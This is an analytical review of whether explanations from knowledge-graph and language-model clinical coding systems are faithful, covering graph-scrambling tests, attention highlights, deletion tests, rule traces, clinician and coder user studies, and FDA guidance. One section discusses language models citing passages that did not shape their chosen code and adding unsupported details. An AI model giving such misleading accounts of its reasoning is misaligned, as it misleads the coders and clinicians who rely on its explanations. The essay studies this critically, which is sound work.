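In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered the knowledge graphs of trained models. None of the tasks was clinical. Two models, RN and MHGRN, answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. Two others, KGCN and RippleNet, recommended music (Last.FM) and films (MovieLens) using a graph of facts about the items.

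They altered every link in each graph with four simple methods:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the names of two randomly chosen links.
- **Relation replacement** gives a link the least plausible name available, according to a separate model that scores how likely a fact is.
- **Edge rewiring** attaches one end of a link to a node that was not a neighbour.
- **Edge deletion** removes all but ten links from the entire graph.

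The fifth method was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error which changes earned a reward. It could only rename links, choosing from the least plausible names. Its reward was high when the question-answering or recommendation model still performed well.

The table gives accuracy for the questions and AUROC for the recommendations, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. Each cell has two figures, one per model.

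| Graph | CommonsenseQA (RN / MHGRN) | OpenBookQA (RN / MHGRN) | Last.FM (KGCN / RippleNet) | MovieLens (KGCN / RippleNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 / 53.4 | 62.0 / 62.0 | 50.8 / 50.8 | 91.3 / 91.3 |
| True graph | 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.8 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 56.2 | 96.6 / 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 67.3 | 56.0 / 56.2 | 96.6 / 97.5 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.8 / 67.6 | 56.0 / 56.2 | 96.5 / 97.5 |
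| Edges rewired | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.6 / 67.0 | 56.0 / 53.7 | 96.2 / 93.4 |
| Edges deleted | 52.2 / 51.0 | 66.8 / 67.6 | 51.0 / 46.0 | 90.4 / 90.2 |
| Learned policy | 55.2 / 55.5 | 67.3 / 67.7 | 56.0 / 56.3 | 96.5 / 97.3 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the graphs as a person would. Their main evidence is how the models performed with graphs altered by the policy. On CommonsenseQA, the alterations cut the average plausibility of the facts from 0.94 to about 0.32, yet the models kept a little over half of the graph's benefit. On three other datasets, the models performed nearly as well as with the original graphs.

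The simple methods gave more mixed results. On CommonsenseQA they removed the entire benefit, so those models did depend on the graph's content. The recommenders did not need the relation names at all but did need links, and RippleNet needed the correct links. The policy was rewarded for the model's performance, so it searched for the false graph that did the least damage. Its results therefore show only that a nonsensical graph can work as well as the true one, not that most do.

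On OpenBookQA, the models still scored 66.8% and 67.6% with only ten links left in the whole graph, about five points above the model without a graph. Replacing the output of the graph component with zeros gave 64.8% and 66.4%. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the facts in the graph, perhaps from the way the extra component changed the training of the rest of the model. This should worry anyone who builds a clinical system, because a comparison with a text-only model would have made the graph seem responsible for all of the improvement. *Structured Information Matters* bases its claim of better coding on that kind of comparison.

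These figures are averages over a test set, and Raman and colleagues altered the whole graph rather than only the relations cited in a model's explanations. A model's accuracy could stay the same while many of its individual answers changed. The experiments are therefore good evidence about whether the models depend on true facts, but only indirect evidence about any single explanation.

### What people made of the paths

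MHGRN explains an answer by showing the path through the graph that received the most attention. From each dataset, Raman and colleagues took 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. They asked three people whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and answer (usability). Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Graph | Readability | Usability |
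|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | True | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA | Altered by the policy | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA | True | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA | Altered by the policy | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question was what sort of cards James chose when he decided not to print them, so as to be more personal. The true graph supplied the reasonable path "print, antonym, handwritten", while the altered graph supplied the unreasonable path "print, not desires, handwritten". But most paths from the true graph also got low ratings, so altering the graph could do little to make the paths less plausible.

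The study is small, and the three raters agreed only slightly (a κ of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raman and colleagues collected a path for every answer choice. A path that connects a question to a wrong answer is unlikely to be relevant, which may explain some of the very low usability scores.

### The test that clinical text classifiers lack

No one appears to have published a scrambled-graph test of a classifier that reads clinical notes, although some paper's supplementary experiments may include one. G_Coder's comparison with random label vectors comes closest, but random vectors remove the graph's structure along with its facts, while scrambling the graph removes only the facts. Researchers could scramble G_Coder's Freebase links, recompute the vectors with the same algorithm, and retrain the classifier. For a patient graph, they could keep every phrase extracted from the note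 and rewire the links between the phrases.

The closest clinical work uses structured records. *KAT-GNN* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) predicts heart disease and death in hospital from diagnosis codes and measurements. It links related conditions using SNOMED CT, a large hierarchical medical terminology, and adds further links based on which conditions occur together. Ablations indicate that the two kinds of links together improve the predictions. But any added links let more information pass between nodes, so only a comparison with the same number of random links could show that the medical content matters.

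The SNOMED CT links may also not connect related conditions. The researchers define the distance between two conditions as the depth in the hierarchy of the most specific category that contains both, and they link the pairs with the smallest distances. If depth is measured from the top, as is usual, unrelated conditions get a small distance because they share only a category near the top, so the published formula would link the least related conditions. This could be a slip in the paper rather than the software, but the benefit is still hard to credit to medical knowledge.

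At least one graph model outside clinical prediction has passed a scrambling test. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents a model of how drugs change gene activity in cells. Shuffling the links lowered its performance from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of networks with no graph. Keeping the links but randomising the descriptions of the genes, proteins, pathways and diseases lowered it to 0.572. A clinical text classifier might also pass, but the links may be less useful to it because a discharge summary already contains much of the information a medical graph could provide.

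### Highlights from the patient-graph system

The patient-graph system's score is the sum of a text part and a graph part, each with its own attention weights. The published highlights show only the text weights, which come from the text encoder alone. After training, changing a patient's graph can therefore change the score but not the highlights.

Suppose the text contributes 0.5 to the expression inside $\sigma$ and the graph contributes 1.5. The score is then $\sigma(2.0)$, or 0.88. Without the graph's contribution, it would be $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. The system would highlight the same words in both cases, even though the graph supplied three-quarters of the total when it was included. Training the text encoder together with a graph may well improve its highlights, but a user can't tell from them what the graph added.

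The researchers give two examples, both for arterial catheterisation, in which a doctor inserts a thin tube into an artery, often to monitor blood pressure continuously. In one note, the system highlights "hypotensive" and "blood pressure", while plain PLM-ICD spreads its attention more evenly. They take this as evidence of better explanations. But the highlighted words only suggest that the patient might have needed the procedure and don't document that anyone carried it out, so a coder could not use them to bill for it.

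In the other note, the highlights include "placing a femoral line" and "a right IJ was placed". A femoral line can go into an artery or a vein, so a coder would need to read further. The right IJ is the internal jugular, a vein in the neck, and the researchers acknowledge that this phrase describes a different procedure, central venous catheterisation. They still count it in the system's favour because both procedures involve a catheter, but for a coder it is evidence for the wrong code.

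The researchers describe the two notes as "non-cherry-picked", but they chose the code because the graph helped most on it. Even so, F1 was only 38.14% with the graph, compared with 18.89% without it. They left this code out of the main figure showing how the model represents patients because low scores might make the representations erratic. If so, that is also a reason not to judge the highlights by this code.

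The paper does not test whether masking the highlighted words or deleting nodes changes a patient's score. It suggests two directions for future work: graph attention networks, which weight individual links, and an evaluation with medical experts. Link weights would raise the same questions as word weights, so the evaluation would need deletion tests as well as expert ratings.

### What the ablations show

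The researchers removed whole categories of information from the graphs, and macro-F1 fell every time. They conclude that each kind of relation contributes. The table gives the results on all codes, in per cent.

| Removed from the graph | Macro-F1 | Precision of the top eight codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.05 | 76.59 |
| Problems | 9.77 | 76.95 |
| Links between problems, tests and treatments | 10.07 | 76.74 |
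| Links between drugs and doses | 10.33 | 76.95 |
| Links for the order of events | 10.34 | 76.62 |
| Links between body parts and problems | 10.38 | 76.72 |
| Drugs | 10.52 | 76.61 |
| Links between body parts and directions | 10.61 | 76.51 |
| Tests | 10.72 | 76.54 |
| Treatments | 10.76 | 76.76 |

The first row exaggerates these losses because it gives the best of the runs that used the complete graph with different layer sizes. Those runs averaged 10.6, and removing all tests or all treatments did not lower the score below that average. Only removing problems, or removing the links between problems, tests and treatments, lowered the score below that of the worst run with the complete graph. The published results list one combination of layers twice, with a macro-F1 of 10.98 in one place and 10.82 in the other, so repeating a run may be enough to change the score.

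By contrast, the precision of the top eight codes rose slightly, from 76.59 to 76.95, when the graph contained no medical problems. The problem nodes may help mostly with rare codes, which affect macro-F1 more than precision, or the differences on both measures may be largely noise.

Removing a category of links also removes any phrase that had no other link, so these results can't separate the effect of losing the links from the effect of losing the phrases. The experiments suggest that medical problems are useful to the model across thousands of patients, but they can't explain an individual decision. To learn why the model assigned a code to one patient, a coder would need to see what happens when that patient's graph changes.

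### Deleting facts from a language model's context

Researchers can make such changes easily when the model receives the graph as text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up material related to a question and gives both to a large language model. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical graph for this purpose. A language model extracted triples from a collection of medical articles to build the graph, which has 53,411 nodes and 133,287 links. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the medical terms in it, turns the path into a short paragraph, and uses that paragraph to guide the search and the answer.

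To explain an answer, the system deletes one node, link or triple from the path and asks the question again. If the answer changes, it treats the deleted part as important. One exam question concerned a baby whose missing kidneys had caused low amniotic fluid, which had led to underdeveloped lungs. The options for classifying the condition included "an association" and "a sequence". The path ran from underdeveloped lungs through persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn, a circulation disorder, to low amniotic fluid.

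| Deleted from the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| The node for pulmonary hypertension | A sequence |
| The name of the link "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The triple linking pulmonary hypertension to low fluid | An association |

The system displayed a message saying that pulmonary hypertension was "the most important condition for answering the question". This is a fair account of what changed the output. But the correct answer is "a sequence", because one defect sets off the others in turn. The node mattered because the model answered wrongly when it was present. A user would probably read the message as support for the model's answer.

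Balanos and colleagues tested the method on questions from two exam collections, not on clinical notes. In the larger set, they report that deleting triples had the greatest impact in 57 cases, deleting single nodes in 41 and deleting links in 30. These account for all 128 cases in the table, so the figures show which kind of deletion mattered most, but not how often a deletion changed nothing. They also report no control for chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers would need to repeat the unchanged question and count how often the answer varies.

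A deletion can also alter more than the fact in question. Removing a node leaves a broken phrase, such as "has risk factor low fluid" with no subject. And because the path guides the search, removing part of it may bring up different articles, which alone could change the answer. Balanos and colleagues found that deleting diseases, symptoms and body parts changed answers most often. But diseases make up 31% of the nodes, so deleting them would account for the most changed answers even if all kinds of node mattered equally.

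The method needed about 20 calls to the language model per question, compared with more than 60 for an earlier method that deletes the text five tokens at a time. A hospital could run it without access to the model's internal vectors. It would suit *KREL* (2026), an ICD coding system in which a language model makes the final decision using hints from a graph of coding rules. Someone could delete or reverse one hint and see whether the assigned code changes.

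### Citations that a language model writes

Language models can also cite a passage to support the code they choose. Unlike attention weights, the citation is generated text, and nothing forces the model to cite what it used. It might choose a likely code based on the clinical text as a whole and then find a sentence that fits. The citation could be accurate, relevant and persuasive without having affected the choice of code.

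In *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, Paoli, Lanza and colleagues (2026) tested a system that assigned ICD-9 codes to 99 synthetic Italian reports and supplied a "text reference" for each code. The system assigned the code for *obstructive* chronic bronchitis when the reference mentioned only chronic bronchitis. It also assigned a code for an injured *driver* in a road accident, although the quoted words did not say who was hurt.

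The researchers found that about 11% of the wrong or imprecise codes included details missing from the report, and suspect that the language models supplied them from their training. The cited passage can't be the whole reason for these codes. A coder who carefully compared the code with the passage would notice the extra detail, but if the model had guessed correctly, the citation would look perfect. The expert panel judged only the codes and used the references as an aid, so the study can't show how often the citations were faithful.

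A masking test would work here too. Researchers could delete the cited sentence, ask the model for the codes again, and compare the result with deleting a different sentence of similar length. They could also alter the fact, such as by changing "On warfarin" to "On paracetamol". If the model still answered haemorrhage and still cited the drug, the citation would not reflect how the model reached its answer. A code might survive the deletion because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the note.

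### When the rules are the computation

Half of Paoli and colleagues' system instead uses a commercial product called Expert.ai, which applies if-then rules to a medical knowledge graph. Users can trace each assigned code back to the rules that produced it. This trace is a record of the computation, so the explanation matches what the system did. If someone removes the fact that triggered a rule, the rule no longer applies, and the code disappears unless another rule also supports it.

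The other half consists of three language models that code the report independently and a fourth that reviews their codes. The system outputs every code found by either half, because the rules don't cover the whole classification. A code that only the language models found therefore has a text reference but no rule trace, and users would need to know which codes lack a trace.

Of the 500 codes that the panel considered correct, the combined system got 368 right (73.6%), 26 nearly right, and 85 wrong, and it missed 21. Paoli and colleagues don't report results for the two halves of the system separately, so the accuracy of the rules alone is unknown. The panel also started from the system's own codes, which may have made the panel more lenient.

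*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a system that records more fully how rules lead to conclusions. The system considers dengue, malaria and influenza, and it reads tables of symptoms and test results, not notes. Each step of an explanation contains the facts used, the name of the rule, the conclusion and a reason. For example, the system can recommend an NS1 test, a blood test for dengue, if the patient has no NS1 result and the test is on the list of approved actions.

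The researchers also removed the system's distinction between findings that nobody measured and findings that someone measured but recorded incompletely. They compared the recommendations before and after for 30 patients, each assessed for the three diseases, and 20 of the 90 changed. In ten of those cases, the system stopped treating unusually concentrated blood as an observed warning sign of dengue and recommended fluids and rest instead of urgent review. Replaying the rules reproduced every change, as it should if the explanation is faithful, and few neural systems can demonstrate this so clearly.

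The word "proof" in the title is too strong, however. Some steps list no more than eight findings, and one omits a numerical condition that the rule checked. Das, Sil and Sarkar themselves call the result a partial execution record. More importantly, the trace does not cover the diagnosis, which comes from an earlier program. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) describes that program, which summarises each patient's evidence in four numbers, then uses a clustering method to divide all the patients in a dataset into two groups. A patient's diagnosis can therefore depend on who else is in the dataset, so no list of that patient's own findings could fully explain it.

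Diagnostic accuracy also varied widely, from 99.6% on one set of dengue patients to 55.8% on another. The explanation system passed nearly all of its internal checks, even on records from the second set, because the checks compare its output with its own files and rules. Das, Sil and Sarkar say they tested whether others can audit the system, not whether its conclusions are clinically correct.

A rule system for notes would also need software to turn the text into facts, and that software could make mistakes. Suppose it dropped the "No" from "No fever" in the invented note and recorded a fever. A rule that connects fever and loss of consciousness with meningitis would then fire correctly on a false fact, and the trace would show every step accurately. A doctor who checked the first line of the trace against the note would find the mistake, if the trace linked the fact to the original words.

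## What doctors and medical coders do with the cited passages

A doctor who reads a cited passage has to decide whether to believe the diagnosis next to it, and a coder has to decide whether the passage justifies the code. Most studies with doctors or coders ask them to rate the passages, which measures plausibility without testing these decisions. A few also measure how quickly and accurately people work with the system.

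### Two doctors rate ProtoPatient

van Aken and colleagues asked two doctors, a specialist and a resident, to try a demonstration version of ProtoPatient on 20 randomly chosen patients. The patients had 203 diagnoses between them, counting correct predictions, false alarms and diagnoses the model missed.

The doctors picked out the 23 principal diagnoses and looked at the prototypical patient for each. In 21 cases this earlier patient showed typical signs of the diagnosis, and in 21 the highlighted parts of the earlier note were mostly relevant. The doctors found the earlier patient helpful for their decision in only 17 cases. So at least four were typical but not helpful, which is a natural result of using the same prototypical patient for everyone with a given diagnosis. Some of the unhelpful cases involved very rare conditions.

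The doctors also judged the highlights in the new patient's own note, this time for all 203 diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Mostly relevant | Partially relevant | Hardly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 78 | 3 | 7 |
| False alarm | 50 | 12 | 9 |
| Missed | 22 | 10 | 12 |

They thought the highlights left out important words for 17 of the 88 correct predictions and 13 of the 71 false alarms, nearly the same rate.

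### Sensible highlights for false alarms

The highlights were mostly relevant for 89% of the correct predictions, but also for 70% of the false alarms. This may be because the model found real risk factors. Highlights the doctors considered plausible include obesity for type 2 diabetes, untreated hypertension for heart failure, and Coumadin for atrial fibrillation. (Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, which doctors often prescribe for that condition.) These are good reasons to suspect a disease even if the patient turns out not to have it.

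Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, since the hospital left many conditions uncoded. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a similar problem in ICD coding. A benchmark listed the code for an injury but not the codes for its cause, so any cause codes a model assigned counted as errors, although the coding guidelines provide for them. "Struck by car" in the invented note would be good evidence for a cause code.

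A less favorable explanation is that the model can find a relevant-looking passage for almost any diagnosis, right or wrong. A doctor using the system sees only the 159 diagnoses it predicts, of which 88 (55%) are correct. Of the 128 with mostly relevant highlights, 78 (61%) are correct, so relevant highlights are only a weak reason to trust a prediction. Poor highlights are more informative, because only 10 of the other 31 predictions (32%) are correct. These percentages are rough because they come from just 20 patients.

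Each explanation could be true of some of the false alarms. To find out which applies, doctors would have to check the full hospital records for each supposedly absent condition. None of the study's five questions was about whether the doctors would accept a diagnosis, so the ratings also can't show whether the highlights misled anyone.

### CAML against a text search

Mullenbach and colleagues gave a physician 100 randomly chosen codes that their models had predicted. Each code came with four snippets, one from each of four methods. The physician didn't know which method had produced which snippet, and selected all those that adequately explained the code. He could also mark a snippet as highly informative.

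| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Search for words like the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML did better than the two other classifiers, but no better than the text search, which finds the four words in the note that best match the official description of the code. The search had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues excluded cases where it found no match, which happens for about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. Even so, the search doesn't use a classifier, so its good ratings can't mean that its snippets are faithful.

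The search can also pick passages that are no evidence for the code. For systolic heart failure, it picked one saying that the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal", which shares the word "systolic" with the code. CAML's snippet was about a leaking heart valve. The physician selected neither, but he marked the snippet from logistic regression, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative.

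### Coders are stricter than other people

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, collected far more ratings. They tried two methods, both named xRAC, for explaining RAC, a transformer that assigns codes using label-wise attention. One takes the four neighbouring words with the highest attention weights. The other is post hoc and trains a simple linear model for each code to imitate RAC's scores, then takes the four words with the highest weights in that model.

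Kim and colleagues took 3,813 codes that both versions had predicted on the MIMIC-III test set and showed raters the two snippets for each code in shuffled order. Two of the raters had no coding experience and six were certified coders.

| Raters | Method | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coding experience | Attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 |
| No coding experience | Linear models | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 |
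| Certified coders | Attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 |
| Certified coders | Linear models | 145 | 212 | 3,456 |

The inexperienced raters accepted 80% of the attention snippets, and the coders accepted 62%. For the linear models' snippets, the inexperienced raters accepted 57% and the coders 9%. If only people without coding experience had rated the snippets, the linear models would have seemed to work reasonably well.

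The groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of snippets both groups chose divided by the number at least one group chose. For "highly informative" attention snippets it was 39%, which works out to about 830 shared snippets, so the coders agreed with only about half of the inexperienced raters' top choices. Any two groups would disagree somewhat, since even professional coders differed a lot when they first marked evidence for MDACE, but that can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for the linear models.

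Each snippet also included five words of context on either side, which may have made both methods look better. In one published example, the code is for dental caries (tooth decay). One method chose the four words "and right heart catheterization", and the other chose four words about abdominal surgery. Both snippets mention dental extractions, but only in the context. A rater who accepted either snippet would be approving words that the method had not selected.

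Kim and colleagues describe RAC as more accurate than human coders but conclude that the system still needs professional coders. The ratings support that conclusion, at least for judging evidence, but the claim about accuracy is weaker. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Kim, 2022) reports that RAC's codes agreed with the hospital's 3.9 times as well as two certified coders' codes did. However, RAC was trained on tens of thousands of summaries from the same hospital, so it had learned that hospital's coding habits, including its omissions. The raters in the xRAC study also didn't assign any codes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the speed or accuracy of coders working with and without the system.

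### Similar records for the case at hand

*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did make such a comparison. Its system, CliniCoCo, suggests codes for Chinese hospital records. It highlights the text using label-wise attention, lets the coder adjust the threshold for suggestions, and shows similar earlier records with their codes.

To find these records, CliniCoCo computes one vector for the whole record and retrieves the three nearest from a collection with carefully checked codes. The retrieved records also help to determine the score for each code:

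$$\hat{y} = 0.3 \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i\, y_i + 0.7\, \hat{y}_{\text{network}}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the earlier record $i$ has the code and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for closer records, and $\hat{y}_{\text{network}}$ is the neural network's own score.

Suppose the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two nearest records have the code for intracerebral haemorrhage, and the network's score is 0.60. The weights of those two records add up to 0.8, so the final score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.66. If the nearest record did not have the code, the final score would be 0.51. Unlike ProtoPatient's prototypical patient, the records that CliniCoCo shows are chosen for the current patient and used to compute the score.

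CliniCoCo compares whole records, though, so its matches are less specific to the diagnosis. The records nearest to the invented note might describe other people struck by cars who were not on warfarin and had no haemorrhage.

Gao and colleagues tested the system with nine coders from a hospital that had not supplied the records. Three had more than five years' experience, three had one to five, and three were interns with less than one. Each coder worked on the same ten records in one of three ways: with the full system, with its suggested codes but no explanations or other aids, or by hand.

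Both versions of the system cut the time per record by 30–40%, to around 10–12 minutes. The full version was slightly slower than the one that only gave suggestions, perhaps because coders spent time using the extra functions, but its users had higher precision and recall. Senior coders using the full system did best, with precision and recall of 0.95.

Interns gained the most from the system, with precision and recall each rising by about 0.25. Yet interns who used the full system still did worse than the system alone, so on balance their changes seem to have made the codes worse. Junior and senior coders who used the system did better than both the system alone and coders working by hand. This fits the xRAC finding that judging the evidence takes expertise.

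The experiment had only nine coders for nine combinations of experience and working method, so a difference between methods could be a difference between people. Records in this dataset have about five codes each, so each coder's results come from only about 50 codes. The version without aids also left out the other methods Gao and colleagues had designed for involving coders, so the comparison can't show how much the highlights or the similar records contributed. In interviews, the coders approved of the similar records and thought they could be especially useful to less experienced colleagues.

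The coders also corrected more mistakes when they used the system, including about three times as many missing codes. But the researchers had planted these mistakes in the doctors' lists of diagnoses when they built the dataset. Catching them is useful, but it is different from catching the system's own wrong suggestions.

### Doctors can misread similar patients

Explanations that show similar patients may also confuse the people they are meant to help. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) asked ten oncologists to think aloud as they looked at predictions that lung cancer would return. The predictions came from a knowledge graph of structured patient data, not from notes. The system explained each prediction by showing two or three earlier patients who had influenced it.

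Seven of the ten said these examples confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach. Some thought the system had compared their patient with just the few people on the screen, when it had learned from more than 1,000. One rejected a comparison because the two patients had received different treatment and surgery. Several wanted to know which factors mattered most or how the risk would change with a different treatment, but examples of similar patients don't show either.

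Four of the oncologists found the system useful, and three would recommend it to a colleague. The oncologists all worked in one hospital and saw only static mock-ups of two cases, for a prediction model that was 68% accurate. A better display might remove some of the confusion. But ProtoPatient's display could easily cause a similar misunderstanding, because it shows a single earlier patient even though thousands of records shaped the prediction.

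### Whether citations help people catch wrong codes

Newer trials have more realistic conditions. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coding specialists. Using a language model significantly reduced coding time without reducing accuracy, though satisfaction varied with the coders' experience and certification. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* describes a randomised crossover trial of the Easy-ICD tool in Norway and Sweden, with coding time and accuracy as the outcomes. It examines longer notes (averaging 307 words) and shorter notes (averaging 166 words) separately.

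*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence a larger role by making the cited sentences an input to the decision. The system splits each candidate code into up to four parts: the cause, the site in the body, the pathology and the clinical signs. It searches the record for sentences that support each part, and a language model then decides whether the evidence is sufficient, although the model could still ignore some of the sentences. In the paper's simulated coding work, coders were faster and more accurate with the system.

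However, a coder could become faster and more accurate overall while accepting more of the system's mistakes. If most suggestions are right, the benefit of accepting the right ones can hide the harm from accepting the wrong ones. Something similar may have happened in the propaganda experiment by Das and colleagues, where the examples seemed to make wrong predictions persuasive.

A trial could test this by planting wrong codes among the suggestions. One group of coders would see only the codes, a second would also see the system's citations, and a third would see the codes with passages chosen by a text search. If citations helped, coders who saw them would reject more of the wrong codes than the first group without rejecting more of the right ones. If the text search helped just as much, the benefit would come from having relevant text to read rather than from an explanation of the model.

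### Evidence for a bill

The US coding guidelines require documentation for a code even if a classifier suggested it. A citation can help the coder find the practitioner's statement, but the classifier's score can't replace that statement.

A citation can therefore support a bill without being faithful. Suppose a later note records a confirmed intracerebral haemorrhage and the system cites it, although the score came almost entirely from "No fever". The code would be correct, and the coder could properly accept it. The hospital would still want to know that the score depended on "No fever", because the same shortcut could produce a wrong code for another patient.

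The cited words have to be in the record. *From Documents to Spans* reports that language models sometimes reword the evidence slightly, so software can no longer match it to the source. For example, a model might cite "warfarin therapy" where the note has "On warfarin". The meaning is the same, but anyone who later checks the code has to search for the original wording. A simple safeguard is to reject any citation that doesn't appear word for word in the note.

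Some codes also need more than one passage. The phrase "in the distant past" is incomplete evidence for a history of smoking, and Beckh and colleagues suspect that it may lack a link to another marked passage. They also found that the evidence for hypertension consists of a few phrases that recur constantly, while almost every passage for past nicotine dependence is different. A coder can probably check the hypertension passages at a glance but has to read the nicotine passages carefully.

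### What the FDA asks of decision support

Different rules apply when software advises a clinician about diagnosis or treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exemption. The FDA issued this version on 29 January, replacing one from earlier that month.

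One condition for the exemption, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. According to another firm, Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also provide relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review.

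A cited passage clearly helps with the patient information, but if it is unfaithful, a doctor who reviews it is not reviewing the actual basis of the recommendation. None of these recommendations amounts to a masking test, so a developer could apparently follow them all and still show passages that had no effect on the score.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. The FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical, but a warning of intracerebral haemorrhage in a patient who has just arrived after a car accident would very likely qualify. A system like ProtoPatient could therefore count as a medical device when it gives that warning, however good its citations are.
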